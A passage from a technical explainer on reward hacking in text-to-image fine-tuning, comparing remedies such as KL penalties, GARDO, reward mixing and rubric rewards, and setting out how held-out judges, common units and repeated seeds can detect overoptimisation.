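$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 69 points corresponds to a win rate of about 60%, which is within the range of 57.2% to 66.0% from the automatic judges for the averaged models. Ideogram 4 gained less, rising from 1204 to 1223.5, or a win rate of about 53%. That still put it ahead of every other open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026.

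These votes are good evidence that the complete recipe improves on the base model. They don't show how much of the gain came from the preference model, because there was no live score for a version trained on preferences alone. The leaderboard also lists only one model for each version of the recipe, so it can't show whether people favor the Arena reward, as Gemini's judgments did, or PickScore, as GPT-5.4's did.

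Both the Arena reward and the final scores come from votes on the same site. The test isn't circular, because users would have had no reason to vote for the fine-tuned images if fine-tuning had mainly exploited the preference model's errors. But the training prompts also came from the site, and its users may have different tastes from, say, professional designers. The gains may also vary by subject. Arena found the original FLUX.2-dev strong in commercial design, art and text rendering but weak in portraits, and the overall score doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed that.

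A 60% win rate is also a modest improvement. Suppose a user generates two images with the base model and keeps the better one. If the user's preferences are consistent, that image beats a third base-model image two times in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best. By this rough measure, fine-tuning helps less than generating one extra image, though it saves the user the time and effort of choosing.

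Rule-based training can help much more. Bhatnagar found that, for some kinds of prompt, people found a correct image among up to three from the base model as often as a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct. But when the prompt specified where objects should be, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%.

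## Can the training be changed so that gains transfer?

Changes to the training can prevent most of the damage to scores from held-out preference models, and sometimes turn a loss into a gain. But the gains are usually small, and the safest methods often give up some of the training reward. Some methods keep the generator close to the base model. Others combine several rewards, or replace the preference model with a reward that is harder to exploit.

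### Limiting the change to the model

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty, early stopping and scaling down the fine-tuned weights. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2 as the reward and used PickScore as the held-out preference model.

Weight scaling is possible because DRaFT leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them, known as LoRA. If a layer of the base model multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$, the fine-tuned layer computes

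$$h = Wz + \alpha\,BAz$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices. Training uses $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 afterwards restores the base model, and values in between give images partway between those of the two models.

Weight scaling worked best of the three methods, and a single training run covers every value of $\alpha$. Early stopping also needs only one run, but a KL penalty needs a new run for each strength. The comparison may be unfair to the KL penalty, which was applied only to the last denoising step. A penalty on every step, as in DPOK, might have done better. The test also used only one generator and one pair of closely related preference models.

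Clark's group had less success in preserving variety. They applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to the aesthetic predictor during training, but the generator's images became nearly identical even at a dropout rate of 95%.

A KL penalty can also cancel most of the gain from training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. The score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty but only to 21.84 with one, an eighth as much. They argue that a strong penalty blocks learning and a weak one fails to stop reward hacking, but they report results for only one strength. In the *PRDP* experiment, by contrast, a strong penalty kept about half of the gain on the aesthetic score without lowering either held-out score.

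### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images. The rationale is that the penalty is needed only for images the training reward overrates and slows learning on the rest. GARDO identifies likely overrated images by checking which ones score much higher on the training reward than on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

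For a batch of $B$ images, let $w_r(y_i)$ be the share of the batch that image $y_i$ beats on scorer $r$. The uncertainty is the difference between its win rate on the training reward and its average win rate on the other two:

$$w_r(y_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[r(y_i) > r(y_j)] \qquad\qquad U(y_i) = w_{\text{train}}(y_i) - \frac{w_{\text{aes}}(y_i) + w_{\text{IR}}(y_i)}{2}$$

Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward, 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$. Using win rates avoids converting between the scorers' scales.

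Training begins by penalising the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. That share grows or shrinks by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty moves outside its range over the last 20 rounds. As written, this rule can't track disagreement, because each scorer's win rates average about one half over a batch, so the average of $U$ depends almost entirely on how often the training reward gives ties. In practice, the share stayed at around 10%.

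GARDO also resets the reference model, which is the model that the penalty compares against. Whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after at most 100 training steps, the current model becomes the new reference. This prevents the penalty from growing until it halts progress, but it also lets the generator drift away from the base model. If the penalty covered every image and each stage reached its optimum, $n$ stages would give

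$$p_n(y|x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After ten stages, the result would be the same as training with a fixed reference and one-tenth of the penalty. Resetting the reference therefore slows reward hacking but doesn't limit how far it can go.

The last component encourages variety. DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, turns each image into a vector. The software then measures the distance $d_i$ from each image to the most similar one in its group of 24, and adjusts the advantage:

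$$\hat A_i' = \begin{cases} d_i\,\hat A_i & \text{if } \hat A_i > 0 \\ \hat A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if two images both have an advantage of 1.4 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.20, the adjusted advantages are 0.07 and 0.28. The more unusual image has four times as much influence. Negative advantages stay unchanged, so the generator isn't rewarded for making bad images that are unusual.

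### GARDO's results

He et al. mainly trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rule-based rewards, using the GenEval checks or a text reader. These experiments therefore test transfer from rules to preference models, not from one preference model to another. The table shows the GenEval runs after 2,000 steps. An asterisk marks a score that GARDO used in its safeguard.

| Training | GenEval (training reward) | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
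|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on all images, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 5.01* | 0.90* | 19.98 |
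| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 5.09* | 0.95* | 24.95 |

He et al. also count the two marked scores as unseen, but PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are cleaner tests. GARDO finishes above the base model on CLIPScore and slightly below it on PickScore and HPSv3. At the same GenEval accuracy, it avoids 88% of the PickScore loss and 86% of the HPSv3 loss caused by training without a penalty. GARDO therefore limits these losses well, but its large GenEval gain still doesn't raise either preference model's score.

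The ordinary KL penalty did raise both, along with CLIPScore, but it achieved only 56% of the GenEval gain. The results on the text task were similar. After 600 steps, GARDO reached 92% text accuracy and an HPSv3 score of 9.75, compared with 86% and 9.89 for the ordinary penalty. After 1,400 steps, GARDO's accuracy rose to 96%, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.51 and its PickScore fell from 22.41 to 22.31. This would be expected if the resets delay reward hacking but don't prevent it.

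These comparisons don't settle which method is better, because the ordinary penalty stopped at a lower training reward. GARDO might have had equally good held-out scores when its own GenEval accuracy was 0.81. A second experiment, which used DiffusionNFT in place of Flow-GRPO, includes a longer run with the ordinary penalty:

| Training | Steps | GenEval (training reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
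|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty on all images | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty on all images | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Here GARDO beats the ordinary penalty on both preference models and reaches a higher GenEval accuracy. This is its strongest result. However, every run, including the one with the diversity term, lost at least a third of the base model's variety.

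The KL penalty can also limit how well a generator learns new skills. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then tested them on ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained with a strong KL penalty 9%, one trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

The GARDO paper also describes training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, which does test transfer between preference models. It reports better scores on unseen rewards for GARDO than for the base model or Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. In its example images, Flow-GRPO added unwanted detail.

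### Mixing rewards

Training on a weighted sum of several rewards makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but the weights are difficult to choose because the scores have different scales. Clark and colleagues tried a few settings, looked at the images, and chose weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. The resulting model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But the fine-tuned model also added detail when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

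When combined rewards are poorly balanced, one dominates training. Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a text reader and reached a text accuracy of 0.91, as high as with the text reader alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the base model's score. The Arena recipe reduces this problem by converting each reward to a standard score before adding them.

Even with sensible weights, a gain on one reward can offset a loss on another. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, and its overall score on UniGenBench, their benchmark of detailed prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding CLIP to the reward raised the score to 61.8, so the mixture restored prompt following but barely improved it over the original model. Some of the oversaturation also remained.

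Ba and colleagues try to avoid such trade-offs with a method called Pareto-guided optimal transport. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt. The images that no other image dominates form that prompt's Pareto frontier. Training then pulls dominated images towards the frontier.

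Suppose a new image scores (0.6, 0.5) on two rewards, and the frontier contains images scoring (0.8, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.9). The squared distance from the new image's scores is 0.05 to the first frontier point and 0.17 to the second. Optimal transport matches a whole set of dominated images to the whole frontier with the smallest total squared distance, so they don't all move towards the same trade-off. Squared distance depends on the rewards' scales, so a reward with a larger scale still gets more weight unless the scores are standardised first.

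The frontier also sets a realistic ceiling on the scores for each prompt. Training that simply maximises a reward keeps pushing the score up, however high it already is. With the frontier, the pressure to raise the score weakens as an image approaches scores that the generator has already achieved for that prompt.

A second stage can raise the ceiling by using better images from the current batch as targets. It treats each image separately, so the transport calculation has nothing to optimise. The loss is the average squared distance between an image and all the images that dominate it.

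During training, GPT-4o periodically checks the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the software drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training began with CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP, and after these checks only ICT and HP remained. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score were not in the mixture, so they offer a test of transfer:

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
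|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo) | 22.744 | 1.150 | 6.277 |
| HPS alone | 22.690 | 1.179 | 6.344 |
| HP alone | 22.769 | 1.169 | 6.288 |
| Sum of four rewards, equal weights | 22.690 | 1.146 | 6.284 |
| Average of four separately trained models | 22.754 | 1.156 | 6.293 |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 22.816 | 1.181 | 6.359 |

The Pareto method scores best on all three, whereas all four weighted sums that Ba and colleagues tried lowered PickScore. But the Pareto method raised PickScore by only 0.07. In earlier work by Ba's group, training the same generator directly on PickScore raised the score by 0.69, about ten times as much, though on different prompts.

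People saw a much larger difference. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto method's image to the base model's 76% of the time. They preferred it to the image from the model trained on HP alone 61% of the time, the lowest rate for any comparison, so much of the benefit may come from using HP as a reward.

The method also doesn't eliminate trade-offs. Its images beat the base model's on all four original rewards for 17.1% of prompts, compared with 13.7% for training on HP alone. On CLIP, they win only 43.6% of the time. The method adds modest overhead. Computing the frontiers takes two hours, or about 12% of the training time, and each step takes 3% longer.

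### Replacing the score with written rules

Adding a new reward or changing how an existing one works can also help gains transfer. For example, ArtifactReward and RSA-FT both improved results on judges not used in training. *AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the preference model with a list of written rules.

One reason to train on written rules is that, after 500 steps of training on HPSv3, a generator produced an image that scored high but didn't match its prompt. The prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, and the generator added a person. A generator trained on the written rules drew the right objects in the right arrangement.

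The method learns its rules from just 256 pairs of images with human choices. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred one image in each pair, then turns the explanations into general rules. A second model checks every image against every rule. If $q_j$ is the probability it gives to the answer "yes" for rule $j$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, q_j(x,y)$$

Logistic regression chooses the weights $w_j$ that best predict the human choices, with a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |w_j|$ that sets the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. The software then finds pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly and requests new rules to explain them. After ten rounds, it keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. The same rules apply to every prompt, whereas the Arena recipe generates a new checklist for each one.

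The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two prompt-following benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. AutoRule is an older method that weights all rules equally.

| Training reward | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
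| AutoRule, from HPSv3's data | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPSv3's data | 62.7 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from PickScore's data | 62.4 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Training on HPSv3 lowered the UniGenBench++ scores and raised the TIIF scores, while training on rules raised both. On UniGenBench++, AutoRule achieves about 85% of AutoRubric-T2I's advantage over HPSv3, so most of the benefit there comes from using rules rather than from learning their weights. These benchmarks don't measure overall preference, and *AutoRubric-T2I* reports no held-out preference scores for the trained generators.

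AutoRubric-T2I includes a small human study, in which 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is about what 600 independent choices would give, but the study used only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The main drawback is that checking 20 rules takes 20 passes through a vision-language model for every image, roughly 3,400 times the computation that a preference model built on CLIP needs.

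### Retraining the judge during training

Mao and colleagues keep the preference model but correct it as the generator learns to exploit it. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses eight reference images per prompt from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. If the generator's images score higher on average than the reference images, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and updates the preference model with the loss

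$$L = -\log R(y_{\text{ref}}) - \log\big(1 - R(y_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

The update raises the scores of reference images and lowers the scores of generated images, so a trick that earned a high score soon stops working.

With PickScore as the starting reward, Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. They preferred its aesthetics to the base model's 72.6% of the time, but its image quality was worse than the base model's. Mao and colleagues didn't score this run with a held-out preference model, so the human evaluation is the only evidence of improvement.

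A second version bases its reward on DINOv2, an earlier version of the network in GARDO, with a small classifier that learns to tell reference images from generated ones. Because this reward includes no preference model, PickScore is a held-out metric. It rose from 21.70 to 21.90, which is 18% of Flow-GRPO's gain from training on PickScore directly and close to the 21% to 25% seen when one preference model replaces another. GenEval accuracy also rose, from 0.61 to 0.69, and people preferred the new images to the base model's on aesthetics 72.4% of the time.

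Part of this improvement probably comes from imitating a stronger generator. But imitation alone doesn't explain it, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered PickScore to 21.60, and people preferred the DINOv2 version's quality and aesthetics more than 70% of the time. The need for better reference images limits the method's use, because developers of the strongest generators may have none. The number of images matters less, as 200 worked about as well as 1,000.

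### Rewarding wins instead of scores

Pref-GRPO, Wang's pairwise method, produced larger gains on held-out preference models than training on UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. It raised FLUX.1-dev's PickScore from 22.42 to 23.02 and its aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.52, while UnifiedReward training raised them to 22.88 and 6.31. On UniGenBench, the base model scored 61.3, the UnifiedReward-trained model 63.6 and the Pref-GRPO model 69.5. The training prompts came from the same automatic pipeline as UniGenBench's prompts, so the smaller gain on T2I-CompBench, an outside benchmark, is better evidence of improvement. There the base model scored 48.2, the UnifiedReward-trained model 50.2 and the Pref-GRPO model 51.9.

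Its UnifiedReward score also rose, but this isn't independent evidence because the pairwise judge comes from the same family. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a group of eight images requires 28 pairwise comparisons instead of eight individual scores.

GARDO's experiments cast some doubt on the theory behind Pref-GRPO, which is that dividing by a small standard deviation causes reward hacking. When He and colleagues removed the division and changed nothing else, the HPSv3 score recovered only 6% of its loss in the GenEval run and 13% in the text run. The division may matter more with preference models, whose scores for similar images are often closer together than rule-based scores. Another method, GRPO-Guard, adjusts the clipping rule instead, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026).

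### Can a training judge still provide evidence?

Many of these remedies bring more judges into the training, which leaves fewer to test the result. Suppose a developer trains on judge B, uses judge A as the test, and then decides to train on the average of the two. Take the same invented variances as before: 0.4 for true quality, 0.3 for error that the judges share and 0.3 for each judge's own error. For the same optimisation strength $s$, the covariance formula gives:

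| Training reward | Rise in true quality | Rise in judge A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge B | $0.4s$ | $0.7s$ |
| Average of A and B | $0.4s$ | $0.85s$ |

Judge A's score rises by a fifth more, but quality improves by the same amount. The additional $0.15s$ is A's own error. Mixing still helps because the average of the two judges has a smaller variance than either one, so the generator reaches the same quality with 15% less KL divergence from the base model. But we can no longer use A's score to measure how much the images improved.

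A fall in A's score would still be informative. Training pushes up the score of every judge in the mixture to some extent, so a score falls only if something else outweighs that push. For example, PickScore fell below the base model's level in Mao's mixture, so the combined reward had clearly failed to improve what PickScore measures.

A judge used in a safeguard has less influence on training than one used in the reward. GARDO uses ImageReward only to choose which images to penalise, which may bias ImageReward's scores only slightly. In the GenEval runs, training with the ordinary KL penalty, which uses neither of GARDO's safeguard judges, scored slightly higher than GARDO on both. GPT-4o has a similar role in the Pareto method, so if it also rated the finished images, it would be judging a model it had helped select.

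## How should an evaluation be built to detect reward hacking?

To detect reward hacking, an evaluation needs judges that had no influence on the training. It also has to check for loss of variety and visible faults, which most preference models miss. The training runs need to be repeated, because one run can collapse while another with the same settings does well.

### Give each judge one job

The final test should use only held-out judges, which excludes any judge used in a safeguard or to choose the checkpoint. GARDO reports two scores that it also used to choose which images to penalise, and the Arena study used Gemini both to choose checkpoints and to measure their win rates.

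Picking the checkpoint with the highest score inflates its measured score even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, and each measured win rate has an independent random error of about 1.4 percentage points. The highest of the five win rates will be about 1.6 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of training steps in advance. If they need to choose a checkpoint, they can use one judge and one set of prompts to choose it, and other judges and prompts to test it.

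*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five scorers to select its training data and to evaluate the result. The generator makes eight images for each prompt, and PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward each rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the preferred half of a training pair, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected half. The resulting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beats the original in 78.5% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, averaged over the five scorers.

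All five scores are training rewards, so the high average is not evidence against reward hacking. Online DPO, which was trained on pairs from the same five scorers, reached 74.8%, so the new method seems better at raising these scores. The comparison with SPIN and SePPO is less fair because Hu and colleagues downloaded finished checkpoints that had not been trained on the five-scorer ranking.

The study's design also weakens its theoretical claim. Its method comes from game theory and aims to handle circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle. But averaging the scorers' ranks gives each image a single number, so the eight images for a prompt can't form a cycle either. A better test would use three of the scorers to rank the training images and keep the other two for the evaluation.

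In its GenEval and text-rendering runs, *GRPO-Guard* trains the generator with a rule-based reward and uses PickScore to monitor image quality during training. The final measure is a "gold score" that combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. According to the paper, all three models score images generated from general prompts in PickScore's validation set, even when the training prompts are about counting objects or rendering text. This can show whether training on a narrow skill has made ordinary images worse.

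The study needs such a measure because it tests a fix for overoptimisation. Flow-GRPO's clipping rule is meant to ignore an update once a denoising step has become much more or much less probable than before. In practice, the rule never limited the increases, so it didn't stop training from pushing too far towards high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard corrects the underlying bias, so that clipping limits increases and decreases about equally. On the text task, it reached a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO when both used a KL penalty.

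PickScore works as a monitor there because it plays no part in the reward. Runs that train on PickScore need a different monitor. In those runs, HPSv2 is also a weaker part of the gold score because it shares PickScore's type of backbone. A good panel has at least one judge with a different backbone and different labels from the reward, and preferably a general vision-language model too.

### Put the scores in common units

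Raw changes in PickScore and ImageReward aren't comparable, but dividing each change by the score's standard deviation puts them in common units. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of 1.23 for PickScore and 0.902 for ImageReward on the same 400 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers PickScore by 0.58 and ImageReward by 0.22. Measured in standard deviations, PickScore has fallen by 0.58/1.23 = 0.47 and ImageReward by 0.22/0.902 = 0.24, so PickScore's fall is about twice as large.

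These deviations apply to one generator and one set of prompts, so an evaluation should measure its own, using images from the base model under test. It should not use images from the fine-tuned model, because training often narrows the spread of scores, and dividing by a smaller deviation would exaggerate every change.

Differences between prompts also affect the standard deviation, because the 400 images come from 100 prompts and some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of the generator. Training compares images for the same prompt, so the most relevant figure is the typical standard deviation within a prompt. If half of PickScore's variance came from differences between prompts, the standard deviation within a prompt would be 0.87 instead of 1.23, and a fall of 0.58 would be 0.67 standard deviations.

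With common units, the transfer gap is a simple subtraction. A transfer ratio is often more useful, because it doesn't grow just because training went on for longer:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\Delta h/\sigma_h}{\Delta r/\sigma_r}$$

Here $\Delta r$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in the training reward and the held-out score since the base model, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_h$ are their deviations on base-model images. A ratio of 1 means both scores rose equally, and a negative ratio means the held-out score fell. Unlike the share of the direct gain, the ratio can be computed without training a second generator on the held-out judge.

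In the Gaussian model, the transfer ratio equals the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores. Developers can measure this correlation before training by scoring several base-model images per prompt with both judges. If the correlation is 0.6 and the transfer ratio later drops to 0.2, the two scores agree less on the images that training favours than they did on the base model's images. The held-out score may still be rising at that point, so the ratio can give a warning before the held-out score falls.

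Ren's grid is a rough example. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a close relative of version 1.4, so the two deviations above should be about right for it, although the prompts differ. Training on PickScore raised PickScore by 0.48 and ImageReward by 0.18, a transfer ratio of 0.51. Training on ImageReward raised ImageReward by 0.61 and PickScore by only 0.01, a ratio of 0.01. A correlation is the same in both directions, so the Gaussian model can't explain both results. Either the small changes are mostly noise, or the two runs moved towards different kinds of image.

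Averaging the judges can hide a fall in one of them. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, the new model's average win rate on the Parti-Prompts benchmark was 77.0%. Its win rate was between 82.7% and 86.7% on four of the five scorers, but only 45.8% on CLIP. On most prompts, then, the new model's image had a lower CLIP score for how well it matched the prompt. The fall is more telling because CLIP scores were among those used to choose the training pairs. A composite such as the gold score has the same weakness, so an evaluation should report every judge separately and highlight the lowest ratio.

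### Follow every judge through training

Developers can't tell from a single checkpoint whether a held-out score is still rising or has already peaked. Yang's group found such a peak by scoring its models every 60 steps. Saving checkpoints takes few resources, and developers can score them later.

Developers can also use the same checkpoints to compare training methods at equal training reward, as *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* does. GARDO's comparison with an ordinary KL penalty on GenEval does not match the methods on training reward.

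### A worked case: ReCAST

*ReCAST* (Chen, Ban et al., 2026) uses a panel of separate judges and repeated runs to test a new way of mixing rewards. The method gives each reward more weight at the stages of denoising where it is most informative, whereas an ordinary mixture keeps each reward's weight the same throughout. For example, a rough layout is enough to show whether an image contains three dogs, but fine texture appears only near the end.

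To find those stages, the researchers take good images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, and add noise up to step $t$. The base model then turns each noisy image back into a clean one 16 times, and the software averages the reward over the results. In the version used for training, the information gained at step $t$ is

$$\Delta D_{i,t} = \log \bar r_{i,t-1} - \log \bar r_{i,t}$$

where $\bar r_{i,t}$ is the average of reward $i$ when denoising restarts from step $t$. If the average is 0.5 from one step and 0.6 from the next, less noisy one, the gain is $\log(0.6/0.5) \approx 0.18$. For GenEval and the text reader, the gains are concentrated at the noisy end. For PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, they are much more even.

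The software divides each reward's gains by their average and converts them to weights:

$$W_{i,t} = a_i\, e^{\,\text{normalised gain}_{i,t}}\, b_t$$

The factors $a_i$ and $b_t$ preserve each reward's total budget and give every step the same total weight. In an example with two steps and two rewards with equal budgets, reward A has normalised gains of 0.5 and 1.5, and reward B has 1 and 1. A then gets weights of 0.19 and 0.31, and B gets 0.31 and 0.19. B's weights differ between the steps even though its gains are equal, because the total weight at each step must stay the same.

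Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT. Each run trained for 120 steps on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, then for 60 more with either a text reader or GenEval added as a fourth reward. For each of these two settings, they tried every combination of five sets of budgets and three random seeds, training one model with fixed weights and one with ReCAST each time, which gave 15 matched pairs.

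The table shows the average scores at the last checkpoint and the number of pairs that ReCAST won. The first row is the total training reward, and the other four rows are held-out judges.

| Score | Text: base | Text: fixed | Text: ReCAST | Wins | GenEval: base | GenEval: fixed | GenEval: ReCAST | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 1.642 | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 | 1.784 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7 |
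| ImageReward | 1.140 | 1.422 | 1.482 | 13 | 1.024 | 1.198 | 1.289 | 9 |
| Aesthetic | 5.388 | 5.486 | 5.578 | 12 | 5.949 | 5.864 | 5.968 | 10 |
| HPSv3 | 12.69 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11 | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.015 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 11 | 2.682 | 2.671 | 2.705 | 9 |

The GenEval runs are the more useful test of transfer. Both methods ended with almost the same training reward, but ReCAST had higher averages on all four held-out scores. Compared with the base model, training with fixed weights raised ImageReward but lowered the other three held-out scores. ReCAST reversed two of those declines and recovered about half of the drop in HPSv3. ImageReward is probably the most independent of the held-out models, since HPSv3 was trained partly on the labels used for HPSv2 and PickScore, and the aesthetic predictor uses the same CLIP network as the CLIPScore reward. Using ImageReward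 as the only held-out model would therefore have been a reasonable choice, but it would have missed the declines in the other three scores.

The evidence that ReCAST beats fixed weights is weaker than it looks in the table. If the methods were equally good and the 15 pairs were independent, ReCAST would win at least 13 pairs only 0.4% of the time, but it would win at least 10 about 15% of the time. The pairs are not independent, because all five budgets for a seed start from the same first stage. With only three seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average difference. For HPSv3 in the GenEval runs, the average difference is 0.56 and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.41, so the interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.6. In the text runs, the average gain in training reward is 0.053 and the standard deviation is 0.049, so that interval also includes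 zero.

An evaluation needs several seeds because runs with nearly the same training reward can differ widely on other measures. In the GenEval runs with fixed weights and a doubled budget for HPSv2.1, the total training reward was 2.715, with a deviation of only 0.006 across seeds. HPSv3 averaged 7.23 with a deviation of 2.74, so at least one of the three models must have scored far below another. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the three runs equally successful. This setting also accounts for more than four-fifths of ReCAST's average advantage on ImageReward. ReCAST had a similar problem across seeds when CLIPScore's budget was doubled.

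The base model's training rewards may have been measured without classifier-free guidance and its held-out scores with it. Its GenEval reward of 0.244 is close to what Zheng and colleagues measured without guidance, while other groups report about 0.62 for the same model with guidance. Its held-out scores look like those of a guided model. If the settings did differ, part of the apparent training gain comes from the sampler, and a transfer ratio based on that gain would be too low. The base and fine-tuned models should use the same sampling settings for every score.

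Chen and colleagues also used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the two methods on 1,000 text-rendering prompts, showing it each pair in both orders. ReCAST's win rate averaged 57.2% over the five budgets and ranged from 47.8% to 65.4%. They used the same judge to find example images from the GenEval runs but didn't report its overall results for those runs, which would have been the most informative. The comparison also leaves out the base model. Because they report results only for the last checkpoint, we can't tell whether the fixed-weight GenEval models had been better earlier in training.

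### Use the same prompts and noise for both models

Test prompts should be new, and some should come from outside the training task. Scores vary so much from prompt to prompt that both models should also get the same prompts and the same starting noise. Let $\sigma$ be the deviation of the score, $n$ the number of prompts and $c$ the correlation between the two models' scores for the same prompt and noise. With one image per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

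$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{n}}$$

For ImageReward, with $\sigma = 0.902$ and 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores is 0.040 if their scores are uncorrelated and 0.018 if the correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, using the same prompts and noise for both models reduces the error as much as generating five times as many images. This error covers only the choice of prompts and noise, so it doesn't replace repeated training runs.

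Another judge can rescore existing images without any new sampling. Gourabathina and colleagues did this for TRAILMIX, a method that steers the generator without changing its weights. TRAILMIX denoises four images at once and pauses after steps 10 and 80 of 100 to make a quick preview of each. ImageReward scores the previews, and TRAILMIX copies high-scoring images and drops low-scoring ones. At the end, it returns the image with the highest ImageReward score, so ImageReward can't also be used to test the method.

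The main evaluation used each benchmark's own checks, such as an object detector. A general vision-language model, Gemma 3, then judged whether the same images showed what the prompt described. "Best of 4" and "best of 8" mean generating 4 or 8 separate images and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score. All figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | GenEval: own checks | GenEval: Gemma 3 | T2I-CompBench++: own checks | T2I-CompBench++: Gemma 3 |
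|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 46.1 | 43.6 |
| Best of 8 | 56.3 | 72.4 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| TRAILMIX | 56.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 45.9 |

With Gemma 3 as the judge, TRAILMIX still beat the best of four images, though its lead on GenEval shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. TRAILMIX had matched the best of eight under the original checks but was clearly behind it under Gemma 3. The images were identical, so the change must come from the judges.

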